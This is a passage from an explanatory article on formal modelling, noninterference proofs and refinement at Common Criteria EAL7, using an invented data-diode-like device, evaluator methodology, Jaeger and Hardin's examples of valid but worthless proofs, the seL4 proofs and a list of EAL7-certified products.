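- After push(x), nothing has changed.

The order objective follows. The high side always gets the lowest waiting number, and everything that comes later has a higher one.

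The definition of a secure state needs both of its conditions. If the vendor had required only that the numbers in q rise, a state with n = 5 and a single waiting message numbered 9 would count as secure. The next message would get the number 6 and join the queue behind number 9, so the proof would fail. The device can never reach the state with n = 5 and message 9 waiting, but the proof has to exclude it, using the condition that no number exceeds n. Finding such extra conditions is often much of the work in an invariant proof.

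#### Proving that the high side cannot affect the low side

An invariant concerns one state at a time, which is not enough to prove the one-way objective. Each reply to the low side may look harmless by itself, but the low side can still learn something if the replies depend on what the high side does. The proof must therefore compare two runs of the device.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced a property for this purpose, called noninterference, in 1982. Let σ be any sequence of inputs, low(σ) the replies that the low side receives during it, and purge(σ) the same sequence without the inputs from the high side. The device satisfies noninterference if

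low(σ) = low(purge(σ)) for every σ.

For example, let σ be send(a), take, push(x), send(b). The low side receives the replies 1 and 2. Removing the high-side inputs leaves send(a), send(b), and the replies are again 1 and 2.

To prove this for all sequences, run the device once on σ and once on purge(σ). The claim is that the low side has received the same replies in both runs, and that n has the same value in both. The proof is by induction on the length of σ:

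- If σ is empty, both runs are in the initial state and nobody has received a reply.
- If the next input is take or push(x), it occurs only in the run on σ. It produces no reply to the low side and does not change n, so the claim still holds.
- If the next input is send(m), it occurs in both runs. The reply is n + 1, which is the same number in both because n was the same. Both runs then increase n by one.

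The queues in the two runs may differ, because the high side may have taken messages in one of them. This does not affect the low side, since no reply depends on q.

Noninterference fits the 2022 edition better than version 3.1. Version 3.1 required a proof about states, but the 2022 component requires a proof that the model satisfies all the formal properties, which may concern whole runs.

### Writing the functional specification

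The functional specification describes every interface through which someone outside the security functionality can send it data, receive data from it or request a service. At lower levels, the vendor may describe some interfaces only briefly. ADV_FSP.6 requires the purpose, method of use, parameters, actions and error messages of every interface, including those with no role in security.

The descriptions must be meaningful. In an example from the Common Criteria methodology, "parameter i is an integer" is not acceptable, but "an integer that indicates the number of users currently logged in" is. The vendor must also list every error message in the source code, even those that no user can trigger. For example, programmers often end a list of cases with a branch for situations that should never arise. If that branch contains an error message, the vendor must list it and explain why no interface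 produces it.

The vendor writes the specification in both a semiformal and a formal version. Since at least the 2012 text, one element of ADV_FSP.6 had required the vendor to describe the interfaces "using a formal style", although the component's title calls for a semiformal specification with an additional formal one. CCMB corrected "formal" to "semiformal" in that element in October 2025. The formal presentation remains a separate requirement, and the vendor may add informal explanations to it.

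For the one-way device, the semiformal version could be a table:

| Port | Input | Action | Reply to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A frame for the high side, up to 1,500 bytes | Number it and add it to the queue | Its number |
| Low | A longer frame | Discard it | "Too long" |
| High | A request for the next message | Remove the oldest message from the queue | The message, or "nothing" |
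| High | Any other frame | Discard it | None |

The table has a case that the model lacks. Real networks limit the length of a frame, so the device must refuse frames that are too long. The vendor therefore adds a rule to the model: if m is longer than 1,500 bytes, send(m) produces the reply "too long" and leaves n and q unchanged. The invariant still holds because the state doesn't change. The noninterference proof needs one more case, which is easy because the reply depends only on m, and m is the same in both runs.

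According to version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, the purpose of the formal version is to provide an alternative view of the interfaces that may expose inconsistencies or gaps.

The vendor then has to show that the properties proved for the model hold for the specification. Read literally, ADV_SPM.1 requires both a formal proof and a semiformal demonstration at EAL7, because the specification exists in formal and semiformal versions. A semiformal demonstration is a structured, rigorous argument that is less than a mathematical proof.

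For a device this small, the formal specification can be the same as the corrected model, so there is little to prove. A real product's specification would also contain details that the model leaves out, such as packet formats. The methodology has no general guidance on ADV_FSP.6 and refers evaluators to their national scheme, so a vendor should agree on the form of this evidence with the certification body before writing it.

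### Writing the design and proving that it refines the specification

The specification covers the product's behaviour observable from outside. The design explains how the product achieves that behaviour, at two levels of detail, subsystems and modules. A subsystem is a large part with a recognisable job. A module is a smaller part whose description must be precise enough for a programmer to write the code without making further design decisions.

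ADV_TDS.6 requires semiformal descriptions of all subsystems and modules and their interactions. The vendor also writes a formal specification of the subsystems and proves that it corresponds to the formal functional specification. Common Criteria version 3.1 describes the goal as showing that all behaviour in the design is "a correct and complete refinement" of the interface that invoked it.

The device could have three subsystems. A receiver accepts frames from the low side and numbers them, a buffer stores them, and a sender delivers them to the high side. Because real memory is limited, the design has to replace the model's unbounded queue with a finite one.

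The buffer has N slots, numbered from 0 to N − 1, and uses them in a circle, so slot 0 follows slot N − 1. The design must track n, the contents of the slots, the position r of the oldest waiting message, and the number k of waiting messages. A new message goes into slot r + k. When the high side takes a message, r moves forward by one and k falls by one.

An abstraction function α maps each state of the design to the specification state it represents. Here it keeps n and builds the queue by reading k slots starting at position r.

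Suppose N = 4, n = 9, r = 3 and k = 2. The oldest waiting message, number 8, is in slot 3, and the next, number 9, is in slot 0. The function α maps this state to n = 9 and the queue of messages 8 and 9. It ignores slots 1 and 2, which may still contain old data.

The vendor proves three conditions:

- α turns the initial state of the design into the initial state of the specification.
- For every reachable design state c and every input i, processing i in the design and then applying α gives the same result as applying α to c and then processing i in the specification.
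- In both cases the replies are the same.

By induction, the design and the specification give the same replies to every sequence of inputs. Any property that depends only on replies, including noninterference, therefore holds for the design if it holds for the specification. Refinement saves work because the vendor proves the difficult property once, for a small model, and then checks each step of the design separately.

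A take input satisfies the conditions because the design moves r forward and reduces k, so α gives the queue without its first message, as in the specification. A push(x) input changes nothing in the design or the specification. A send(m) input also satisfies the conditions as long as there is a free slot, since α then gives the queue with m at the end.

#### When the buffer is full

If k = N when a message arrives, the proof cannot continue, because the queue in the specification grows to N + 1 messages and no state of the design represents a queue that long. The specification does not cover this case, so the vendor has to decide what the device should do.

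An engineer's first idea might be to refuse the message and tell the low side that the buffer is full. Ordinary network equipment does this all the time. Consider what happens with a single slot:

| Inputs | Replies to the low side |
|---|---|
| send(a), take, send(b) | 1, 2 |
| send(a), send(b) | 1, "full" |

The lower sequence is the upper one without its high-side input, but the replies differ, so the device no longer satisfies noninterference. An attacker with a program on the high side could use this to send secrets out one bit at a time. The program takes the waiting message to send a 1 and leaves it there to send a 0. An accomplice on the low side then sends another message and can tell from the reply which bit was sent. By repeating this, they could transfer an entire file in the forbidden direction.

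The buffer therefore adds an obligation that the reply to the low side not depend on k. The vendor can meet it by having the device drop the message silently when the buffer is full. The low side still gets the number n + 1, but can now infer only that the message reached the device, not that the high side will get it.

The model also has to change, because it doesn't allow for lost messages. In the new version, an accepted send(m) has two permitted outcomes. In both, the reply is n + 1 and n increases by one, but only one adds the message to q. The invariant holds either way, since a missing message leaves the remaining numbers in order. The noninterference proof needs no change, because the reply and the new value of n are the same in both outcomes. The refinement proof now has to show that the design always produces one of the permitted outcomes.

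This solution limits what the vendor can promise. If the security target includes an objective that every message reaches the high side, the vendor must prove that too, but cannot, because silently dropping messages makes it false.

Alternatively, the vendor could keep the original model and assume that the high side always reads fast enough to keep the buffer from filling. The vendor would state this assumption in the security target as an objective for the environment, and in the explanatory text as an unproven assertion. It is a poor choice here because the attacker's program may be running on the high side and can stop reading at any time.

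A less obvious mistake would be to make the model too permissive. Suppose the vendor changed it to let the device answer send(m) with either a number or "full", without specifying when. The set of possible replies would then be the same whatever the high side did, so the model would satisfy a weak form of noninterference. The leaking design would also count as a correct refinement because it gives only permitted replies, even though it chooses between them according to what the high side has done.

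Refinement therefore preserves noninterference only under certain conditions. To preserve it in the design, the vendor can specify the low-side replies completely in the model, as in the version with silent dropping, or prove noninterference again for the design. ADV_TDS.6 requires a refinement proof but no new proof of the security properties, so the vendor must check for this problem itself.

### Mapping the design to the implementation

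The formal proof stops at the subsystems. The vendor maps subsystems to modules and, for ADV_IMP.2, maps the design to the entire implementation of the security functionality. The implementation can be source code, firmware or a hardware description, but it must be in the form the developers work with. If they obfuscate their code before compiling it, the evaluators need the readable version and details of the obfuscation tool. The evaluators also need any build scripts and compiler settings that determine which parts of the code end up in the product. The vendor can let the evaluators read the code at a site of its choosing instead of handing it over.

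At EAL4 and EAL5, under ADV_IMP.1, the vendor only has to map a sample. ADV_IMP.2 requires a complete mapping. According to the Common Criteria methodology, this means that every part of the design must appear in the code and every part of the code must have a place in the design.

The requirement to account for all the code matters most for security. Suppose a programmer on the one-way device left in a diagnostic routine that lets an engineer on the high side reset the message counter. The low side would see its receipt numbers restart from 1, so the high side could send signals by resetting the counter. All the proofs would still be correct, because neither the model nor the design contains the routine. But the vendor would have to assign the routine's file to a module, and no module in the design has that function.

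The mapping is reliable only if the vendor makes it carefully. The vendor may simply assign each source file to a module, and under the methodology, this mapping counts as complete if it looks plausible from file names and folders. A reset routine hidden in a file called `receiver.c` could go unnoticed at this stage. Review and testing may still find it, but no proof at EAL7 covers the code.

### Why formal proof comes at the top

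A proof covers every behaviour in the model, while tests cover only a sample. Suppose a tester tries every sequence of 20 inputs on the one-way device, ignoring the contents of the messages. With three kinds of input, there are 3²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion. At a thousand per second, this would take 40 days. If the buffer has 1,024 slots and starts empty, none of these sequences would fill it, so the tester would never see the reply "full". The refinement proof exposes the problem whatever the size of the buffer.

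Proof can also reveal mistakes that tests would repeat. According to version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, a product may be inadequate because its developers misunderstood the security requirements or implemented them badly. Tests are good at finding bad implementations, but a developer who thinks of the "full" reply as normal network behaviour will write a test that expects it, and the leaking device will pass. A noninterference proof forces the developer to state what the low side may learn, and the "full" reply then conflicts with that statement. Version 3.1 adds that informal arguments are especially prone to error when relationships between users, data and operations become complicated.

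This advantage is limited to behavior that the model includes. The model of the one-way device, for instance, has no clock. If the real device replied more slowly when its buffer was nearly full, the low side could measure the delay, and the noninterference proof would not rule out that leak.

Cost also explains where formal methods fall on the scale of levels. Part 5 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), describes the levels as balancing assurance against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it. Each new kind of input adds a case to every proof. The one-way device has only three kinds of input, so its proofs fit on a page. A firewall with user accounts, remote administration and adjustable rules would need a separate argument for each administrative command and for each way a command could affect the filter.

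For this reason, EAL6 and EAL7 also require a simple design. Under ADV_INT.3, the vendor must show that the security functionality is well structured and not overly complex, using a measure it has justified. The Common Criteria methodology suggests counting the decision points and possible paths through the code, and treats unused or redundant code as an obstacle to understanding. The aim is a product that people can analyse completely. Some of the benefit of EAL7 may therefore come from the simplification needed before the vendor can prove anything.

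A vendor can add a formal model even at EAL4, because ADV_SPM.1 depends only on ADV_FSP.4, which that level already includes. If a vendor certified the one-way device at EAL4 augmented with ADV_SPM.1, it would have to prove both the invariant and noninterference for the model. But it could argue the link to the functional specification in prose and would not need a refinement proof for the design, so the problem with the full buffer might go unnoticed.

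## How evaluators check a formal proof, and what it leaves out

When the vendor of the one-way device has finished its models and proofs, the laboratory has to decide whether to accept them. For years the international methodology offered little help. Its 2008 edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, defined no evaluator actions for certain high-assurance components because there was no agreed guidance on them yet. National certification bodies therefore wrote their own guidance. Germany's BSI published AIS 34, a methodology for EAL5 and above, in 2004, and its AIS 39 deals with formal methods.

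In 2008, DCSSI, then the French government's directorate for information security, published *Target of evaluation's security policies formal modelling* (NOTE/12.1), which explains step by step how to evaluate a security policy model. The note adapts the steps in Germany's AIS 34 from version 2.3 of the Common Criteria to version 3.1. Several of these steps reappear in the 2022 methodology, so the note is still a good guide to what evaluators do with a proof.

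### From the proof tool to the security target

Evaluators begin by collecting the scientific literature on the notation and the proof tool and looking for known pitfalls that could introduce a contradiction into a proof. The 2022 methodology adds a requirement that the vendor's version of the tool have no known soundness bug, which would let it accept a false statement. CCMB also mentions a simple experiment: deliberately put an error into the model and see whether the tool detects it. A tool that fails this test is useless, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will detect other errors.

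To assess what the vendor has modelled, the evaluators then use the security target to list the properties that a vendor should ideally prove, given what formal methods can do at the time. They compare this list with the properties the vendor did prove. For the one-way device, the list contains both objectives. If the vendor had proved only that messages arrive in order, the evaluators would see that the one-way objective was missing, and the vendor would have to justify the omission. DCSSI concedes that the wording of the standard doesn't seem to require such a list.

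Much of the work concerns hypotheses, which are anything a proof uses without proving it, down to the axioms of the logic. The vendor must list all of them, justify each one and show that they don't contradict one another. The list must include assumptions that are implicit in the model. For example, the model of the one-way device has three kinds of input, so its proofs assume that nobody can change the queue or the counter in any other way, although somebody who opens the case can. The evaluator may accept this hypothesis if the security target has an objective for the environment that covers it, such as keeping the device in a locked room.

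Evaluators also rerun the proof with the vendor's tool and read any paper proofs. Under the 2022 methodology, their results must be identical to the vendor's. Rerunning the proof is the most mechanical step, and it shows only that the tool accepts the files.

The remaining checks compare the model with documents in ordinary language. Evaluators check whether any requirements the vendor left out of the model contradict it. Suppose the security target for the device also required a status page on the low side that shows how full the buffer is. The noninterference proof still succeeds because the model omits the page, but the page would reveal the high side's activity to the low side. Under DCSSI's note, evaluators must give a fail verdict in such a case. They also check that the functional specification includes every interface and restriction in the model. If the model rejects frames longer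 than 1,500 bytes, the specification must include that limit.

Most of these steps depend on a person's judgement. The vendor and the laboratory can easily disagree about them, so DCSSI offers a meeting beforehand, and each side prepares a list for it of the objectives that need a formal proof. A vendor would do well to ask for such a meeting in any scheme, because adding a property to a finished model can mean redoing the proofs.

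### Whether the vendor has modelled enough

Version 2.3 of the standard required a vendor to model at least its access control and information flow policies, if the state of the art allowed it. Version 3.1 let the vendor list the policies to model, and DCSSI noticed that it gave laboratories no criterion for objecting to the choice. Evaluators could check that the model covered the listed policies, but they could not fail a vendor for listing too few. The vendor of the one-way device could have listed only the order of messages and relied on ordinary evidence for the one-way rule.

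The French scheme restored the check by instructing its laboratories to examine the scope of the model under version 3.1 in the same way as under version 2.3, comparing it with the ideal list. The standard did not require other countries to do the same, so two certificates at the same level could be based on models of very different scope.

France also divided the decision between the laboratory and the certification body. The laboratory judges the model only against the state of the art, which DCSSI calls the "in the best of formal worlds" point of view. The certification body may then relax the verdict by referring to models it accepted in the past, or by weighing what the modelling brings the vendor against the investment in the product. It may use this economic argument only if the vendor commits to doing better in future evaluations. It still fails a model that falls short of what completed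 evaluations have achieved.

Some such flexibility was probably unavoidable, since hardly any commercial product would satisfy a list of everything formal methods could in principle prove. But it means an accepted model showed what the certification body considered reasonable for that vendor in that year. The note does not require anyone to mention the concession on the certificate, and a buyer would see the same level either way.

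The 2022 edition closes this gap in principle by requiring the model to cover the whole security target. The rule soon met resistance. TrustCB's *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ* (2024), from a Dutch certification body, told smart card vendors that the formal model was "no longer practical" under the new edition. The temporary European exception for chips and Java Card platforms followed. It covers most of the products the rule was going to affect, since these types account for almost all EAL6 and EAL7 certifications in the last 20 years, according to the Joint Interpretation Library. In December 2025, ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025) brought a similar interpretation into the European Union's scheme, which lets vendors model only the parts of the security functionality that are meaningful for assurance.

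This is still stricter than version 3.1. Under the 2024 exception, the minimum scope is public and the same for every vendor of a given type of product, and the certificate shows which level applies to the modelled part. TrustCB points out that a vendor whose chip has a code loader must claim it and model it, which makes it hard to narrow the claim creatively. It also considers the minimum for Java Card platforms to be what vendors were already doing, so for them the 2022 edition has in practice written down what they already did.

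### Valid proofs that establish nothing

A proof tool can accept a worthless proof. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) collects ways this happens, some through carelessness and some through malice. Jaeger worked at DCSSI, and many of the examples concern the hypotheses and tools that its evaluators have to examine. The examples use B, a method for refining specifications into programs, and Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq.

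#### Contradictory specifications

If a specification contradicts itself, any statement can be proved from it, including the claim that a product is secure. Suppose a specification says that a number v equals both 0 and 1. Then 0 = 1, so "0 = 1 or P" is true for any statement P. But arithmetic also proves that 0 is not 1, so P must be true. Jaeger and Hardin found that most B tools would report such a specification as "100% proven".

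No tool can detect every contradiction in a formal specification, because the problem is undecidable. A developer who writes a program from the specification will eventually notice a contradiction, because no program can meet both requirements. But the Common Criteria do not require developers to derive a program from the policy model, so a contradiction there can go undetected throughout the evaluation.

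The vendor of the one-way device could easily make this mistake with the full buffer. Its original model adds every message to the queue. Suppose the vendor tries to rule out a full buffer by adding the hypothesis that the queue never holds more than N messages. In the model, N + 1 send inputs in a row put N + 1 messages in the queue, so the hypothesis contradicts the model, even though it looks like a harmless statement about memory size. The tool will then accept a proof of noninterference for any design, even the one that leaks through the reply "full".

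A consistent version would instead restrict the inputs to sequences in which the high side takes its messages early enough. An evaluator could then recognise this as an assumption about the environment that an attacker on the high side can break.

Contradictions can also come from rules built into the notation. In B, every set a developer declares is finite and non-empty. If a developer forgets this and writes something that requires an infinite set, the automatic prover finds the contradiction and uses it to complete all the remaining proofs. In Coq, Jaeger and Hardin define lists of red and blue numbers but leave out the empty list. Each list then has to be built from a shorter one, so no such list exists, and a developer can prove any statement about all such lists.

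The remedy is for the vendor to show that the specification describes something possible, by writing a small program that satisfies it, proving that each type has at least one element, or running the model on a few inputs. Under DCSSI's note, evaluators use the vendor's own justification to check that the hypotheses are consistent, which is a weaker test. An evaluator could reasonably ask for a working example as well.

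#### Programs that obey the letter of a specification

Three other examples involve a malicious developer who proves that a program agrees with its specification, although the program is dangerous.

The first example is an airlock with two doors that must never be open at the same time. The developer proves that every operation preserves this rule, but the B method requires the rule to hold only before and after each operation. The malicious program for opening door 1 also opens door 2, waits, and locks it again before finishing. The proof is valid even though an intruder can walk through the airlock during the wait.

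In the file system example, the operation for reading a file has a precondition that the file exists, so the specification allows anything to happen if somebody calls it for a file that doesn't. The malicious program uses this freedom to create a hidden file, put a secret in it and give an accomplice the right to read it. Jaeger and Hardin recommend specifying what the system does in every case, even if it does nothing.

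In the last example, an operation returns a list of user accounts, and the specification doesn't fix their order. The malicious program sorts the list in ascending order if the administrator's password comes alphabetically before the attacker's guess, and in descending order otherwise. By changing the guess, the attacker can halve the number of possible passwords with each call. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, so 38 calls are enough to find the right one. An honest developer could prevent this by requiring that the list depend only on the set of accounts. The malicious program could still leak the password through how long it takes to respond.

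A model of the one-way device has the same weakness if it permits the reply "full" without specifying when. Refinement preserves the specified properties of results, but not limits on what the results may depend on. Jaeger and Hardin admit that code review or testing might catch their programs, which they kept simple on purpose, but warn that real ones are much harder to find.

#### Mistakes in the logic and hidden assumptions

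The tool itself may be wrong. Jaeger reports that he and a colleague rebuilt the logic of B inside Coq to check it. They found no contradiction, but several statements that the standard book on B presents as theorems do not follow from its rules. One is that if two pairs are equal, their first elements are equal. Nobody had checked something so obvious, and the people who built provers for B had in effect added these statements as axioms without knowing it. These axioms seem to have done no harm, but other well-established tools have contained real contradictions, so evaluators search the literature and check the version number.

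Even with sound tools and a good specification, a proof holds only under its assumptions. Jaeger and Hardin give an example from PKCS#11, a standard interface for devices that store cryptographic keys. The device never reveals a key directly, but it can encrypt and decrypt messages and export a key in encrypted form for another device to import. In a model that treats encrypted messages and encrypted keys as different types of data, one can prove that no sequence of calls reveals a key. But in the real device, both are strings of bits, so an attacker can export key K encrypted under key W, have the device decrypt the result with W as if it were a message, and obtain K.

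The type distinction was an assumption that nobody had written down. As Jaeger and Hardin point out, every successful attack on a proven system must violate some assumption, so the list of assumptions is a good place for an attacker to start. The laboratory's experts can also use the vendor's list to plan their attacks on the one-way device. They can try to violate each assumption on it, for instance by disturbing the power supply to change the message counter.

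### No level requires proof about the code

The developer of the airlock and file system programs used a method that continues down to code, so the programs had to agree with a specification. At EAL7, the refinement proof stops at the subsystems, so a dishonest programmer can add lines directly to the source code without invalidating any proof.

*Mind the Gap* (Beckert, Bruns and Grebing, 2010) points out that the Common Criteria do not require verification of program code at any level, although many researchers had expected certification to create a market for it. It adds that the vendor's tests need no formal connection to the security model or the design. A vendor could therefore prove one set of properties and test another, even by honest mistake. The paper also cites Rance DeLong and John Rushby, who found that the gap between the evaluated documents and the actual product grows with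 the level. The step from EAL6 to EAL7 fits this finding, because both formal descriptions it adds concern levels of abstraction above the modules.

Beckert and colleagues also explored what code-level evidence might look like. They used a new implementation of Mondex, the electronic cash card, for which other researchers had written specifications directly into the Java code and proved that the program satisfied them. One standard functional requirement lets the vendor choose what the product should do when its audit log is full. In the Mondex code, the method `abort_if_necessary` handles this case. Its specification requires that, if the log is full, the method stop with an error and leave both the log position and the card's state unchanged.

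This specification could describe the code and also serve as part of the functional specification and the design, and the proof that these agree would be trivial. Code-level proof ties the requirement more closely to the program. But this specification covers only one method, so the vendor would still have to show separately that every event that belongs in the log passes through that method.

Later editions have not added a requirement for code proofs. The 2022 edition requires a much broader formal model, but the vendor must link it only to the functional specification. For the source code, ADV_IMP.2 still requires a mapping. Neither of the main changes to Part 3 in the 2026 edition concerns code. Vendors may supply code proofs voluntarily, and Beckert and colleagues think these could even replace functional testing. They doubt that a new level above EAL7 would help, since it might make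 industry even less willing to use formal methods.

### Whether mapping, testing and attacks fill the gap

EAL7 does examine the code, but by means other than formal proof. The vendor maps all of the code to the design and tests the product down to the implementation. The evaluators repeat all the tests and then attack the product with the highest attack potential in the methodology. How effective these checks are depends on the kind of flaw.

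The mapping mostly shows that nothing is missing or left over. Evaluators must check that it is accurate for the "interesting" parts of the design, which CCMB says should normally include at least the claimed security functions. They may sample the rest of the code. According to the methodology, examining all the code in detail is usually impractical and probably would not raise assurance. This is hard to accept for the small products that are candidates for EAL7. *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) surveys kernels that keep programs of different sensitivity apart, and every one for which a size was available had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, few enough for a careful team to read.

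Tests are good at finding ordinary programming errors, such as a wrong port number or a buffer that overflows on a long frame, but poor at finding rare conditions. Suppose a programmer makes the one-way device reset its counter when the high side sends a particular 64-bit value. A tester who tries a million values a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. A reviewer who reads the right file would see the check for that value in a minute, so in this case the mapping and the review matter more than the tests. An accidental flaw that depends on timing or on the order of events can be just as rare, and much harder to spot in the source code.

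The evaluators can also try attacks that the vendor's model does not cover, such as measuring response times, disturbing the hardware or opening the case. A proof about the code would usually miss these too, because it also rests on assumptions. If the attacks fail, this shows only that particular experts did not succeed in the time they had.

The evidence about the code at EAL7 is therefore of the same kind as at EAL4, but there is more of it, and it is easier to gather because the vendor has had to simplify the product. Unlike the formal evidence about the design, none of it supports a statement about every possible input. If the laboratory can compile the source code itself and compare the result with the delivered product, it can at least be sure it reviewed the right program. For some of the checks, CCMB describes this as potentially easier and more reliable than inspecting samples.

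### What the seL4 proofs cover

The proof of the seL4 microkernel goes beyond what EAL7 requires. A microkernel is an operating system core that controls only memory, processor time and communication between programs, leaving device drivers and file systems to other software. Zhao and colleagues put seL4's size at about 9,000 lines of C and assembly language.

In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant, that the kernel's C code can do only what an abstract specification permits. This is refinement, as in the design of the one-way device, but here it extends to the code. The proof also rules out whole classes of programming error, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

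Code can match its specification and still be insecure, so the team also proved security properties of the specification and carried them down to the code. By 2011 it had proved that a suitably configured kernel stops programs from changing data without permission. In 2013 it added a proof of a form of noninterference. For that proof, the team first had to remove some choices the specification had left open, including some about which program runs next, because code could have made them based on secret data. Jaeger and Hardin's password program depends on this kind of open choice.

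The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translates C correctly. Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed this assumption in 2013 for a version of the kernel on ARM processors. They used a formal model of the processor's instructions to turn the machine code into a description of what each function does. They turned the C code into the same kind of description and used automatic solvers to prove, function by function, that the two agree. A compiler bug that changed the kernel's behaviour would have made this comparison fail.

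The proofs also assume that the processor works as its model describes, that the hand-written assembly code and the start-up code are correct, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly. Devices that can write to memory directly must be switched off, trusted or confined by hardware. The noninterference proof does not cover leaks through timing. The proofs apply only to particular configurations, so a developer who moves to a different processor or switches on several cores must check whether they still hold.

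The assumption that the hardware works correctly can be false. In January 2018 researchers published Meltdown, an attack that let an ordinary program on many Intel processors read memory the processor should have kept from it. A kernel proof that assumes a correct processor cannot rule out such an attack.

| | EAL7 evaluation | seL4 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Most detailed description with a proof | Subsystems of the design | C code, and machine code in some configurations |
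| Properties | Derived from the product's security target | Agreement with the specification, protection against unauthorised changes, noninterference without timing |
| Source code | Mapping, review and tests | Proof, except for assembly and start-up code |
| Hardware | Examined if it belongs to the product | Assumed to be correct |
| Attacks outside the model | Laboratory tries them | Not covered |
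| Development site, delivery and user guides | Laboratory examines them | Not covered |
| Who can check the evidence | Laboratory and certification body | Anyone, since the proofs are public |

To have a kernel with these proofs certified at EAL7, a vendor would still need a security target, semiformal descriptions of every module, a measurable life-cycle model and a laboratory to test and attack the kernel. When Beckert and colleagues wrote in 2010, the project behind seL4 had verified its kernel but had not had it certified. A vendor can also obtain an EAL7 certificate without proving anything about the product's code.

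A vendor that built a product on seL4 could still use the proofs as evidence. The abstract specification could become the formal functional specification for the kernel's part of the product. The team's more detailed specification, which lies between the abstract one and the C code, could become the formal design. It is hard to predict whether that would be enough. Beckert and colleagues found the standard so vague about the use of formal methods that they expected the outcome to depend on the evaluator.

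## Which products have reached level 7

In July 2025, Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* included 1,794 products with active certificates, only three of them at EAL7 and two at EAL7+. France had issued the three EAL7 certificates, in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Germany and the Netherlands had each issued one EAL7+ certificate.

The portal's full product list of June 2024 names the products counted in these statistics, as does sec-certs, a database that gathers certification documents automatically. The table also includes older certificates that are no longer active.

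| Product | What it is | Level | Country | Issued | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode | One-way network device | EAL7+ | Australia | Mid-2000s | Expired |
| Virtual machine of ID Motion V1 (Gemalto) | Smart card software | EAL7 | France | March 2013 | Past the usual five years |
| Virtual machine of Multos M3 | Smart card software | EAL7 | France | July 2013 | Archived in September 2019 |
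| ProvenCore for Arm (ProvenRun) | Operating system | EAL7 | France | 2019, according to ProvenRun | Past the usual five years |
| Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE | One-way network device | EAL7+ | Germany | April 2021 | Expired in April 2026 unless renewed |
| MultiApp V5.0 Java Card Virtual Machine (Thales) | Smart card software | Probably EAL7 | France | October 2022 | Active until October 2027 |
| Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode (Fox-IT) | One-way network device | EAL7+ | Netherlands | September 2023 | Active until September 2028 |
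| MultiApp V5.1 Java Card Virtual Machine (Thales) | Smart card software | EAL7 | France | November 2023 | Active until November 2028 |
| The same, in four configurations | Smart card software | EAL7 | France | February 2026 | Active until February 2031 |

Two points in this list are uncertain. The level of MultiApp V5.0 is inferred from the date of its certificate, which sec-certs gives as October 2022. The EAL7 certificates counted in 2025 include exactly one that France issued in 2022. It is less clear which product the French certificate of 2020 belongs to. It could be ProvenCore's, but ProvenRun gives the year as 2019, and the portal normally archives certificates after five years, so one from 2019 should have left the active list before July 2025. The 2020 certificate is now more than five years old too, whichever product it belongs to.

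The only product lines certain to have a valid level 7 certificate today are Fox-IT's data diode and Thales's virtual machine for smart cards.

### Data diodes

A data diode is the real counterpart of the invented one-way device. It typically sends light through an optical fibre from a transmitter on the low side to a receiver on the high side, and has no part that could send light back. The low side gets no receipts, so it can't receive the "full" reply that leaked information in the invented device. In the earlier notation, low(σ) is empty for every sequence of inputs σ, including purge(σ), so low(σ) = low(purge(σ)) and noninterference holds.

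It is harder to show that the hardware has no hidden return path. A component in the receiver might emit light, or the two sides might share a power supply through which activity on one affects the other. Engineers can check for such paths only by examining the circuits and components. A diode's simple hardware is probably a stronger reason to trust it than the formal proof is.

Tenix, an Australian defence company, was the first to reach EAL7+ with a device of this kind. Fox-IT's current certificate adds to EAL7 the components ALC_FLR.3, which covers handling reported flaws, and ASE_TSS.2, which requires a fuller summary of how the product protects itself. Arbit added only ALC_FLR.1.

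Most network protocols rely on acknowledgements, which cannot come back through a data diode's one-way fibre. Customers therefore run proxy software on both sides to imitate the missing replies. A certificate for the hardware alone does not cover this software, although it handles every file sent through the diode.

### A virtual machine inside a smart card

Thales's MultiApp V5.1 is a smart card that can serve as a passport, an identity card, a payment card or a driver's tachograph card. It runs Java Card, a reduced version of Java that lets several applications, called applets, share one chip. The applets may come from different companies that don't trust one another.

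According to ANSSI (2023), France's national cybersecurity agency and certification body, the EAL7 certificate covers only the card's interpreter, a loop that takes the next instruction of a compiled applet and runs the function that carries it out. The rest of the platform and the chip underneath each already had a separate EAL6+ certificate.

#### The rule that Thales modelled

The interpreter enforces a firewall between applets. Every object on the card belongs to a context, which is roughly the package of applets that created it. Thales sets out the rules in the security target, *MultiApp V5.1 Java Card Virtual Machine* (2023). Let c be the context of the applet that is running, and let o be an object it tries to use. Slightly simplified, the rules are:

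- If o is a global array or an entry point to the card's runtime environment, the applet may use it.
- If o is an ordinary object, the applet may use it only if context(o) = c.
- If o is a shareable object from another context, the applet may call only the methods that the owner has published for sharing. Further conditions depend on which applets are active.

For example, if a payment applet tries to read a field of an object that holds a passport key, the interpreter compares the applet's context with the object's and blocks the read because they differ.

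This comparison does not protect the buffer through which the card receives commands, because all applets share it. If the payment applet could store a reference to the buffer in one of its own objects, it could later read or change data meant for the passport applet. A second policy therefore allows only the runtime environment to store a reference to the buffer in an object's field. Applets can still use the buffer while they handle a command.

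The formal model covers the access rules, the flow rules and the attributes on which they depend. These make up all 12 functional requirements that Thales claims for the interpreter. The evaluation used version 3.1 of the standard, under which Thales could have modelled fewer, but the model already has the coverage that the 2022 edition requires. Thales achieved this by claiming few requirements. The security target lists about 60 others for the Java Card platform and marks them as not used.

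#### What lies outside the model

Thales modelled a single run of the virtual machine. The model leaves out the library functions that applets call and the installation and deletion of applets. It also leaves out the initial settings, such as which applet is selected, because other software sets them before the interpreter starts.

The proof shows only that the firewall rules hold throughout a run if it begins with correct settings. If the installer mistakenly gave the payment applet and the passport applet the same context, the test context(o) = c would succeed for every object that either of them owned, and the firewall would let each applet read the other's data. Thales proved that a run never changes the list of registered applets, but the list must be correct at the start. The security target makes unique identification of applets an objective for the environment.

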